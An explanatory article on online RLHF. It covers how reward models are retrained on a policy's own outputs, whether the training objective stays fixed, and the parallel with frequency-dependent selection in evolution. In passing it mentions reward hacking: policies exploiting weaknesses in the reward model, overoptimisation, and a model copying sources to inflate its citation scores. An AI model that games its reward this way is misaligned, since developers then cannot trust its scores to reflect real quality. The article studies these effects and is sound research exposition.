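# Retrained reward models and policy-dependent data in online reinforcement learning from human feedback

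## How does online RLHF work, and what would it mean for its objective to stay fixed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its outputs. Judges compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In the simplest version, this happens once. In online RLHF, developers keep collecting comparisons during training, on responses from the current language model, and retrain the scoring model on them. When this is done in separate rounds, it is also called iterated RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the online version to train a model that summarises text, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In *Training language models to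 follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that their steps for training the scoring model and the language model "can be iterated continuously".

The language model therefore learns from scores that depend on its own earlier outputs, and it is unclear whether the training objective stays the same throughout or changes with the model. The question is of interest partly because arguments from evolution often compare a training run's objective with fitness, which they treat as the single objective of natural selection. But a type's fitness can depend on how common it and its rivals are. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it is a standard reason to doubt that selection has a single objective.

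### From comparisons to scores

The language model being trained is called the policy. The term refers to the model's probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, and training changes those probabilities.

A comparison label records which of two responses to a prompt a judge thinks is better. Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices because, in early experiments, people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving absolute scores. Choices are also noisy. The labelers who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats each label as one toss of a weighted coin, where the weight is the probability that a judge will prefer the first response in the pair.

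The reward model turns these tosses into scores. It is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the reward. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a single score and that the difference between two scores alone fixes how often judges prefer one response to the other:

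$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) compare the scores to chess players' Elo ratings, which also predict results from rating differences.

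To fit the reward model, developers minimise a loss over the comparisons they have collected:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over comparisons. A comparison in which the reward model puts the winner one point ahead contributes 0.31. If it puts the loser one point ahead, the contribution is 1.31. When judges prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the average loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of exactly one point, so minimising the loss amounts to matching the judges' rates of preference.

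These formulas depend only on differences between scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score does not change any predicted preference. So if a new reward model scores every response to a prompt three points higher than the previous model did, the increase makes no difference to the policy. A change in the spread of the scores does matter, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a standard mean and variance to keep its scale consistent across training.

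### The policy's objective

It would be natural to train the policy simply to raise its expected reward. Developers almost always subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before RLHF:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and $\beta$ sets its weight in the objective. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and coherent, and keeps the policy near the range of text on which the reward model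 is valid. Staying near that range is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by the true standard stalls or falls.

For a given reward model this objective has an exact solution, which Dong and colleagues use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, which is easy with three responses but infeasible for a real language model. Developers instead approximate the best policy through many small updates, often using proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

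### One prompt, two rounds

A round consists of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and training the policy. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the policy can give only three responses. The numbers are made up, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Share at the start | Score in round one | Share after round one | Score in round two | Share after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
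| A: one sentence | 60% | 0 | 31% | 0 | 37% |
| B: a short paragraph | 35% | 1 | 50% | 1 | 58% |
| C: a long answer with headings | 5% | 2 | 19% | 0.5 | 5% |

In round one, the policy generates pairs of responses at its starting rates. Excluding pairs of identical responses, 82% of the comparisons are between A and B, 12% between A and C, and 7% between B and C. The sampling distribution is how often each response appears in these comparisons. Judges label the pairs, and a reward model fitted to the labels scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. Training then multiplies the three responses' shares of the policy's output by 1, 2.7 and 7.4 and rescales them to sum to 100%, which raises C, the long answer, from 5% to 19%.

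Round two repeats these steps with the new policy. The judges now see a different mix of comparisons, with B against C making up 31% and A against B down to half. Developers retrain the reward model, which changes its parameters, and this time C gets only half a point. Training against the new scores brings C back to 5%. Some contractors may also have left, or the developers may have rewritten the judges' instructions.

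This account involves two implicit design choices. The first is how much of the old comparison data to keep. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares keeping only the latest batch, keeping everything, and keeping a sample from each round. If the developers in the example pool two batches of equal size, B against C makes up about a fifth of the round-two data instead of 31%, so the sampling distribution lags behind the policy. The second is which policy to use as the reference in the KL penalty. The table uses the original model in both rounds, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) notes that practical iterative algorithms can apply the penalty against the previous round's policy. With that reference, the same round-two scores would leave B at 68% and C at 16%, so the policy's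 objective depends on the reference as well as the scores.

### Three things that can move

Response C's score fell by 1.5 points between the rounds. Three different things could have caused the drop, and much of the confusion about whether "the reward changed" comes from not distinguishing them.

The change may be the correction of an error. If round one yielded 200 comparisons between different responses, only about 37 of them involved C, and its high score may have been due to chance. More data would then correct the estimate, but the quantity being estimated would not have changed.

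The drop could also persist with unlimited data. The target reward is the reward model that training would produce from unlimited comparisons drawn from a given sampling distribution. Suppose judges prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to A 88% of the time, and C to B only 30% of the time. No three scores can reproduce those rates, because the comparisons with A put C a point above B, while the direct comparison puts C below B. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training handles this conflict by minimising the average mismatch between predicted and actual preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. With the pair frequencies from round one, the best fit gives B about 1.1 points and C slightly more. With those from round two, it gives B about 1.35 and C about 0.95. The order of B and C flips even though the judges' preferences haven't changed and there is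 no sampling error.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) also distinguish the estimate, a reward model fitted to a finite dataset, from the target, the best reward model "given unlimited data". They argue that the target generally differs between the original policy's responses and the current policy's, assuming that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Munos and colleagues state the dependence more broadly, and write the ideal reward model with the policy that generated its data as a superscript. Pukdee and colleagues' result limits this dependence. If some set of scores reproduces the judges' preference rates on every pair, those scores minimise the loss under any weighting of the pairs, and the target stays the same among the responses that the data connect.

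Finally, the judges' own answers may change, so that the same two responses, shown again, would split the judges differently. The weight of the coin then changes, whereas ordinary disagreement among judges is compatible with a fixed weight. This can happen when the mix of judges changes, even if no individual does. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three responses and three types of rater in nearly equal numbers. When one type is slightly rarer than the other two, a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives one response; when that type is slightly more common, the policy always gives a different one. Many experiments exclude such changes by design. Wolf and colleagues, for example, replace the human judges with a gold reward model, a fixed and much larger model that supplies all the labels, so any change they observe must come from the estimate or the target.

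### Three senses of "fixed"

Whether the objective counts as fixed also depends on what has to stay the same. For example, a baker might sell three kinds of bread and change the mix from week to week.

The objective in online RLHF stays fixed if each response to a prompt keeps the same reward whatever the policy currently produces, apart from a constant added to the rewards of all responses to that prompt. This is like a baker selling each type of loaf at a set price, however many she bakes.

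In a second town, the price of each type of loaf falls as the baker makes more of it. Her weekly takings are still a fixed function of the mix of loaves she bakes, so if she keeps only the changes to the mix that bring in more money, the value of that function keeps rising. Similarly, training has a fixed policy objective if the value of one unchanging function of the whole policy rises during training, even if the scores of individual responses change.

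In a third town she has one customer, who buys only if he likes this week's bread better than last week's. His rule never changes, but suppose he prefers white to seeded, rye to white, and seeded to rye. She can switch from seeded to white, then to rye, then back to seeded, and he will buy every time. No function of the mix can rise at every step, because it would have to end above its starting value even though the mix is the same. She therefore has only a fixed rule, meaning a constant procedure for handing out reward.

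If the score is fixed, the policy objective is fixed too, because the expected score minus a KL penalty with an unchanging reference is then a single function of the policy. The policy objective can also be fixed when the score is not, as the second town shows. A fixed rule is the weakest of the three conditions. Online RLHF meets it whenever the developers don't change the procedure, and "be preferred to your own recent outputs" is one such rule.

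A small change in procedure can decide which sense applies. *RRC* (2026) concerns a method that scores a response by how many of a set of other responses it beats. If those other responses come from a fixed reference policy, a response's expected score does not depend on the policy being trained, and it stays constant as long as the judge does not change. This is true even if the judge's preferences are cyclic, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the other responses come from the current policy instead, a response's expected score can change as the policy is trained.

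A fixed policy objective also requires more than a formula. For any loop that meets their assumptions, Gauthier and colleagues define a function that gives each policy its expected reward, minus the KL penalty, under the reward model that its own outputs would produce. They also show that standard iterative training follows only part of this function's gradient, because each update is computed with the current reward model held fixed, without accounting for the policy's effect on the next one. The function may therefore decrease during ordinary training, and if it does, it is not the process's objective in the sense used here.

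The judges affect all three senses of a fixed objective, in different ways. If their answers depend on the policy in a consistent way, the scores of individual responses change, but some function of the whole policy may still rise throughout training. If their answers drift for outside reasons, such as a new contractor or revised instructions, the same policy can earn different rewards in different months, and no function of the policy alone could describe what training is increasing.

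## How do developers retrain reward models on the current policy's outputs?

Developers can train a reward model once and keep it frozen while the policy learns, retrain it between rounds of policy training and keep it fixed within each round, or update it during a run while the policy is still learning from it. A frozen reward model gives each response the same score throughout training, even if that score is wrong. Under the other two schedules, scores can change, and how much they change depends partly on who supplies the labels and how much old data the developers keep.

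Developers usually retrain a reward model because it becomes less reliable as the policy improves. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, attributes this to the first batch of comparisons, which uses responses from the initial language model. Few of those responses deserve a high reward, so the reward model learns little about how to rank better ones. The survey also describes repeated rounds as expensive and time-consuming. Developers of language models work in batches partly because of cost. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes updating the policy after every labelled pair from updating it after a very large batch, and uses batches because each update is expensive.

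### Updating within a run

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early system that updated its reward model continuously while training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agent acted and learned from the current reward model's predictions. At the same time, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a separate process fitted the reward model to every comparison collected so far. An experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of the contractors' time.

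In the standard setup, the researchers trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour as they needed, and sent the contractors the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. The sampling distribution therefore depended on the reward models as well as on the policy. The researchers also slowed the labelling during training, so that the rate of new labels fell by about half each time the run's length doubled. Each doubling thus added roughly the same number of labels. Since the researchers kept all the old labels, those from the latest doubling made up a shrinking share of the data, which would tend to make the reward model change less as training went on.

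Because the reward changes during training, they also chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate such changes. For the robots, they adjusted a setting that encourages varied actions, because an agent may otherwise explore too little when its reward changes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, also warns that the reward "may be non-stationary because we update it during training".

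To test whether continued labelling mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, and it performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers attributed this to changes in the agent's behaviour during training, which meant that a reward model fitted to early behaviour captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong agent presumably loses many more points than it wins, so its clips would contain little evidence about the value of winning one.

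In this test, a program supplied the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the standard of judgment never changed. New comparisons corrected the reward model's estimates in situations that the early clips had hardly covered. The Pong result is a good reason to keep retraining, but it is not evidence that retraining changes the goal.

### Refreshing between rounds

Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek have each published an account of retraining reward models between rounds. Anthropic's is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Meta's is *Llama 2* (2023), which covers its Llama 2-Chat models, and DeepSeek's is *DeepSeekMath* (2024), about a model that solves mathematics problems.

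| Account | Source of the labels | When the reward model changes | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, or a program that reads the true reward | Throughout the run | All kept |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | About weekly, for about five weeks | Mixed with the new data |
| *Llama 2* | Paid annotators | As weekly batches arrive, 14 in all | All of Meta's own helpfulness data kept for the helpfulness model |
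| *DeepSeekMath* | A rule that checks the final answer | Between rounds, with two rounds tried | 10% of the training mix |

Bai and colleagues wanted comparisons between better responses than their initial model could produce, and they expected a policy trained to score highly to supply them. They had crowdworkers compare responses from each week's policies, added the new comparisons to the existing ones, and trained new reward models and new policies. They note that "online" is a slightly unusual name for this, because they trained a new policy in each iteration instead of continuing with the old one. One week's policy affected the next through the comparisons collected on its responses. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they also showed crowdworkers several policies at once, from different points in training and different weeks.

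Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained without the weekly data. But the weekly models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses, and another using the same number split evenly among three sources: the initial model, the weekly policies, and a system that generated several responses (usually 16) and kept the one an early reward model scored highest. Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

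This rules out the amount of data as the explanation, so the experiment is fairly strong evidence that newer data helps. It is weaker evidence about why, because it does not isolate the weekly updates. Two of the three sources in the mixture were new, and the best-of-16 responses may account for some of the gain. Better labels may also account for some of it, since Bai and colleagues say that the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that its quality probably improved.

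Meta worked at a much larger scale, collecting about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and recorded how much better the chosen one was. Meta trained five successive versions of the policy with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without comparisons from the latest policy. It also says the reward is meant to capture human preferences for Llama 2-Chat's outputs "rather than *any model* outputs". In the terms introduced earlier, Meta was aiming at the target reward for its current policy's sampling distribution. It still kept comparisons from public datasets in the reward model's training data because they did no visible harm and might help prevent the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

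### What happened to accuracy as responses improved

Reward models are less accurate at comparing good responses than at comparing poor ones. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on held-out comparisons from each of their three sources. It agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the initial model's responses, 70% of those from the best-of-16 system and 67% of those from the weekly policies. All three figures are for the same reward model, so the decline does not mean that it got worse from week to week.

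Some decline in accuracy is unavoidable if two good responses tend to be close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two responses' scores differ by half a point, judges prefer the better one only 62% of the time, so even a perfect reward model could not predict individual labels more often than that. Bai and colleagues mention this effect, and also that good responses may take more skill to tell apart and that their data contained fewer of them.

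Meta's results fit the same explanation. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called it "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. The share of close calls rose sharply over successive batches. In a hypothetical case where the four categories went from 25% each to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, average accuracy would drop from 66% to 62% even if accuracy within each category stayed the same. In Meta's actual training, more data generally improved the reward models, and the gains had not levelled off by the end.

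Falling accuracy on newer responses is therefore poor evidence that the objective has changed. It does suggest that later rounds are more sensitive to small changes in the data or the judges, since such changes can reverse the order of two nearly tied responses.

Meta also checked whether its policy was exploiting the reward model. It scored the policy's outputs with a second, more general reward model trained on public data, and did not see the two models' scores diverge. Meta suggests that repeatedly updating the reward model may have helped prevent this, but it did not report a matching run with a frozen reward model to test the idea.

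### How much the old data weighs

Even when developers keep all the old comparisons, larger rounds have more influence on the reward model. Meta's first weekly batch contained 5,561 comparisons and its last contained 249,356. In a pool of all 14 batches, the last three would make up 45% of the comparisons and the first seven 20%. A reward model trained on this pool would mostly reflect recent policies. Meta's actual mix was more complicated because it trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety on different blends of data.

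As the policy changed between Meta's batches, new annotators also joined, existing ones gained experience, and Meta deliberately moved them from simple prompts to harder ones. It also collected more conversations with several turns. A reward model trained after the last batch could therefore differ from an early one partly for reasons unrelated to the policy's outputs.

In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's researchers trained a policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and rewards each response according to how its score compares with the group's average. They were concerned that an old reward model might not be good enough to supervise the policy as it changed, so between rounds they generated new training data from the current policy and continued training the existing reward model on it, with earlier data making up 10% of the mix.

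In the blue sky example, comparisons between the short paragraph and the long answer make up 31% of the new batch, but only about a fifth of the data when that batch is pooled with an older one of equal size. If replayed older data made up 10% of the mix instead, their share would be between 28% and 29%, much closer to what the current policy produces. The older data would still have some influence, because the reward model starts training from the parameters it learned in the previous round.

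*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applies the same pattern as Anthropic's to agents that carry out spoken or written instructions. The researchers ran two rounds on a tower-building task and added the second round's feedback to the first's before updating the reward model.

DeepSeek's two rounds improved results on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and the first round helped most. The reward model's labels came from a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct. This standard stayed the same across rounds, since no annotators joined or left and a correct answer remained correct however often the policy gave it. The scores of individual responses could still change, because the reward model only approximated the rule and its errors depended on its training data.

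At the start of each round, DeepSeek also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, the other part of the policy's objective. Meta's penalty used the original policy as its reference.

### Rewriting the criteria during training

Developers can also adapt the reward as the policy changes without retraining a reward model. Some have a language model grade each response against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. If the criteria change during training, the scores change too, even though the grader's parameters stay the same.

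*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searched the web for each question and wrote initial criteria, which stayed in use throughout. At each training step, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received several of the policy's answers to a question, along with their search results and the existing criteria, and wrote new criteria. Some of the new criteria rewarded strengths or new information that the existing ones had missed. Others penalised bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to score well on citations. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

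To limit the number of added criteria, the researchers kept those that best separated the current answers. Suppose there are four answers and one criterion requires stating how many patients a trial included. If two answers do so, the four marks have a standard deviation of 0.5. If three do, it is 0.43. If all four do, it is zero, and the researchers remove the criterion. They also remove any criterion that no answer meets.

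Removing a criterion that all four answers meet does not immediately affect which of them the policy learns to favour, because their order stays the same. But if some later answers omit the number of patients, they are not penalised until GPT-4.1 writes a similar criterion again. The reward for a desirable feature can therefore depend on whether the policy's other answers already have it. The initial criteria limit this dependence because they cannot be removed.

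This system uses the same procedure to write and select the criteria at every step, but the same answer can earn different scores at different times. Knowing the procedure is not enough to tell whether some fixed function of the whole policy nevertheless increases during training.

Shao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised their model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This comparison does not include a model trained with a frozen set of criteria, so it does not show how much of the gain came from changing the criteria.

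Other methods revise the reward criteria before use and then keep them fixed. In *Reward Engine* (2026), developers test a reward for agents that use software tools against counterexamples, repair it, check that each repair still handles earlier cases, and freeze it during use. The paper contrasts this with EvoRubrics, in which the rubrics and policy develop together as adversaries, so the reward changes while the policy is learning from it.

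### Rewards checked by a program

If a program can check an answer, developers may not need a learned reward model. DeepSeek did without one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), its reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning in the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the developers as saying they avoided a neural reward model because it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. *Euston* (2026), on training a model not to go along with false mathematical statements, describes a simpler reward. A response earns one point if its final verdict matches the stored label, and training never calls another model. The policy therefore cannot earn reward by producing text that merely appeals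 to a judge model, though the reward also misses finer distinctions that a judge could make.

Such rewards do not move in the way that a retrained reward model's scores can. As long as the developers leave the program and the stored answers alone, the same response always earns the same reward. The push that training gives to a response may still depend on the policy. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and a share $p$ of the group is correct, then a correct answer receives

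$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A correct answer's advantage is 1.7 when a quarter of the answers are correct and 0.6 when three quarters are. It shrinks as correct answers become more common, but it always stays positive and above that of a wrong answer. For large groups, and leaving aside the KL penalty and GRPO's other adjustments, the average update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the policy's probability of answering correctly. This function stays the same throughout training and increases with $p$, so the policy objective is fixed even though the size of the advantage changes.

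The KL penalty can change during training as well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training ran for 10,400 steps and that the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement changed the formula for the policy's objective, although the reward rules stayed the same. Here too, a fixed function, the expected reward, may be rising. Just after a replacement, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero. The penalty can't be negative, so if the policy ends the next 400 steps with a higher value of reward minus penalty, its expected reward must have gone up. If this happens in every 400-step stretch, expected reward rises from one replacement to the next.

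### What the published accounts settle

Readers cannot tell from the name of a training algorithm whether or when developers updated the reward. DeepSeek used GRPO with a refreshed reward model in DeepSeekMath and with fixed rules in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while Shao and colleagues used a version of GRPO with criteria that changed at every step. To determine whether a response's score could change during training, readers need to know when the developers changed the reward model or rubric, whose responses they used, and what they did with the old data.

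Bai and colleagues and *Llama 2* describe much of how Anthropic and Meta retrained reward models for their 2022 and 2023 models, but both companies may since have changed their methods. DeepSeek has described different schedules for different models, so even an accurate account of one model is a poor guide to how a developer will train the next. Ouyang and colleagues say the steps can be repeated continuously, but that doesn't establish how often OpenAI repeats them now. Shao and colleagues released their data, code and models, so outsiders can inspect how the reward changed during the run.

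## When does frequency-dependent selection leave evolution without a fixed objective?

Even if retraining changes the scores of individual responses, training may still be raising one fixed function of the policy. In evolutionary theory, selection likewise sometimes raises a fixed function even though each type's fitness depends on the mix of types, but in other cases no such function exists. The equation used to distinguish these cases also describes an idealised form of policy training, so the results apply to such training whether or not evolution is a good model for AI training in general.

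### Selection with constant fitness

Take a population of several types whose offspring always resemble their parents. Type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and has fitness $f_i$, its growth rate per head. The replicator equation gives the change in its share:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

A type spreads if its fitness is above the population's mean $\bar f$ and declines if it is below. When every $f_i$ is constant, the mean can change only because the shares do:

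$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_i x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness rises until all the surviving types are equally fit. With two equally common types of fitness 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and rises at a rate of 1. When the fitter type reaches 90% of the population, the mean is 2.8 and the rate has dropped to 0.36.

This is the simplest version of what Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Fisher was concerned with sexual populations, where only part of the variance is passed on. Sewall Wright's adaptive landscape, from 1932, illustrates the idea as a map. Each point is a possible make-up of the population, its height is mean fitness, and selection moves the population uphill. When fitness is constant, it is a fixed score, and its mean is a fixed objective for the whole population.

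### When fitness depends on the mix

If a type's fitness depends on the other types around it, the rate of change has a second part:

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \mathrm{Var}(f) + \sum_i x_i\,\frac{df_i}{dt}$$

The sum is the average change in the types' own fitness as the population changes. It can be negative and large enough to outweigh the variance.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Individuals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator's fitness is $3x$ and a defector's is $1+4x$, so defectors always do better and spread. Mean fitness is $1+3x-x^2$, which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. When half the population cooperates, the variance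 in fitness contributes +0.56 to the rate of change of mean fitness, and the drop in both types' fitness as cooperators become rarer contributes −1.31, so mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.75.

Selection still has a fixed objective here, because the share of defectors rises throughout, but selection does not raise mean fitness. With only two types whose fitness depends on the current mix, some fixed function always rises, because the population can only move along a line and never reverses direction.

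Mean fitness is also a poor guide because its trend can change when selection doesn't. Suppose everyone who meets a cooperator gets 5 less than before. Both types lose the same amount at every mix, so the difference in their fitness and the population's path stay the same, but mean fitness now rises along that path, from −2 to 1. Similarly, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change what training favours. If that constant varies from round to round, average reward can rise or fall for that reason alone, so average reward across retrained models is weak evidence about whether the objective is fixed.

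Mean fitness does rise if payoffs are symmetric, meaning that whenever two types meet, both get the same payoff. The rate of increase is then twice the variance in fitness. Genes are the classic example. In regions with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects its carrier, but two copies cause serious disease. The gene does well when rare and badly when common, so its fitness depends on its frequency. In the standard model, each combination of genes has constant fitness, and a child with one copy is equally fit whichever parent supplied it. The payoffs between genes are therefore symmetric, and the population moves towards an intermediate frequency at which mean fitness is highest.

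Symmetry means that if more of type A raises B's fitness, more of B raises A's fitness by the same amount. The fitnesses are then the slopes of a single surface. Game theorists call a game with such a surface a potential game. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) point out that only narrow classes of games, such as these, reduce exactly to optimisation. They argue that in most games selection can favour the fitter types at every moment without optimising a fixed objective.

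### Rock, paper, scissors

A population with three types can cycle. If the types play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, each type's fitness is the share of the population it beats minus the share that beats it. Each win is matched by a loss, so mean fitness is always zero. When rock is common, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again.

Under the replicator equation, the product of the rock, paper and scissors shares stays constant because the three growth rates sum to zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) simulates a population that starts at 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors. The product was 0.0350 at the start and 0.034995 after 50,000 small steps, when rock was back near its starting share, at 42%. The exact path is a closed loop, so no function of the shares can increase all the way along it.

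In a training run of this kind, the average reward would stay flat while the policy kept changing. Garrido-Merchán warns that developers could mistake this for convergence and recommends checking how much a best response to the current policy would gain.

The loop depends on the exact payoffs and on small steps. If a win gains more than a loss costs, the population spirals in towards equal shares, and the product of the shares is a fixed function that rises. With the original payoffs and larger steps, the population spirals outwards. The distance from equal shares then rises, but only because each step overshoots. A cycle of wins therefore allows selection to have no fixed objective but does not guarantee it.

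Kerr, Riley and colleagues (2002) built this game from three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock-paper-scissors*. One strain makes a toxin, one resists it, and one, the sensitive strain, is killed by it. Resistant cells outgrow the toxin producers because making the toxin slows the producers' growth, and sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth too. The researchers grew all three strains together in shaken flasks, on plates where each transfer preserved the spatial pattern of the colonies, and on plates where each transfer scrambled it.

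All three strains survived on the undisturbed plates, where patches of the strains continually displaced one another. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the toxin producers wiped out the sensitive cells, and the resistant cells then displaced the producers. The flasks come closest to the random mixing that the replicator equation assumes, but the strains did not cycle endlessly there, because nothing could beat the resistant strain once the sensitive one was gone. The experiment is good evidence that competition between real organisms can be cyclic. It also shows that being the final winner is weak evidence of fitness, since the sensitive cells would have outgrown the resistant ones had any survived.

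### The same equation in policy training

We can apply the replicator equation to a policy by treating $x_i$ as the probability of response $i$ and $f_i$ as its reward. Under this equation, a response becomes more likely if its reward is above the policy's average.

A policy gives each response a raw number, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Under the replicator equation, each logit changes at a rate equal to the response's reward minus the average reward. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this is a natural gradient at the level of the policy's outputs. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than by how much the parameters change, as an ordinary gradient does.

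With a fixed reward, the equation has a simple solution:

$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,t\,r(y)}$$

This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with time $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. So in the blue sky example, where $\beta$ was 1, running the replicator equation for one unit of time gives the same shares as round one. Fisher's result implies that expected reward rises throughout.

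Developers usually follow ordinary gradients. Hennes and colleagues show that these gradients multiply each logit's rate of change by the response's current probability. The logits of rare responses therefore change slowly. At the start of the example, the long answer C scores 1.55 above average and has a 5% share, while the short paragraph B scores 0.55 above average and has a 35% share. Under the replicator equation, C grows at 155% per unit of time and B at 55%. Under the ordinary gradient, C grows at 17% and B at 28%, so the best response initially grows more slowly than the second best.

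The extra factor matters even between equally good responses. The replicator equation keeps the ratio of their probabilities constant, but in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical model of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually crowds out the other correct ones. A response's growth therefore depends on how common it is, even though its reward does not.

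In biology this would count as frequency-dependent selection, because fitness simply is the growth rate. In policy training, reward and growth rate are separate, and the extra factor changes only the growth rate. An ordinary gradient of expected reward still raises expected reward, provided that the steps are small and the reward model is frozen. The factor alters the route and the speed, and sometimes which of several equally good policies training reaches. (All of this treats each response's logit as separately adjustable. In a language model, responses share parameters, so training on one also changes others.)

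### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO normalises rewards by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Only the division can change what training favours, although the normalisation as a whole looks like frequency dependence because it compares each response with others from the same policy.

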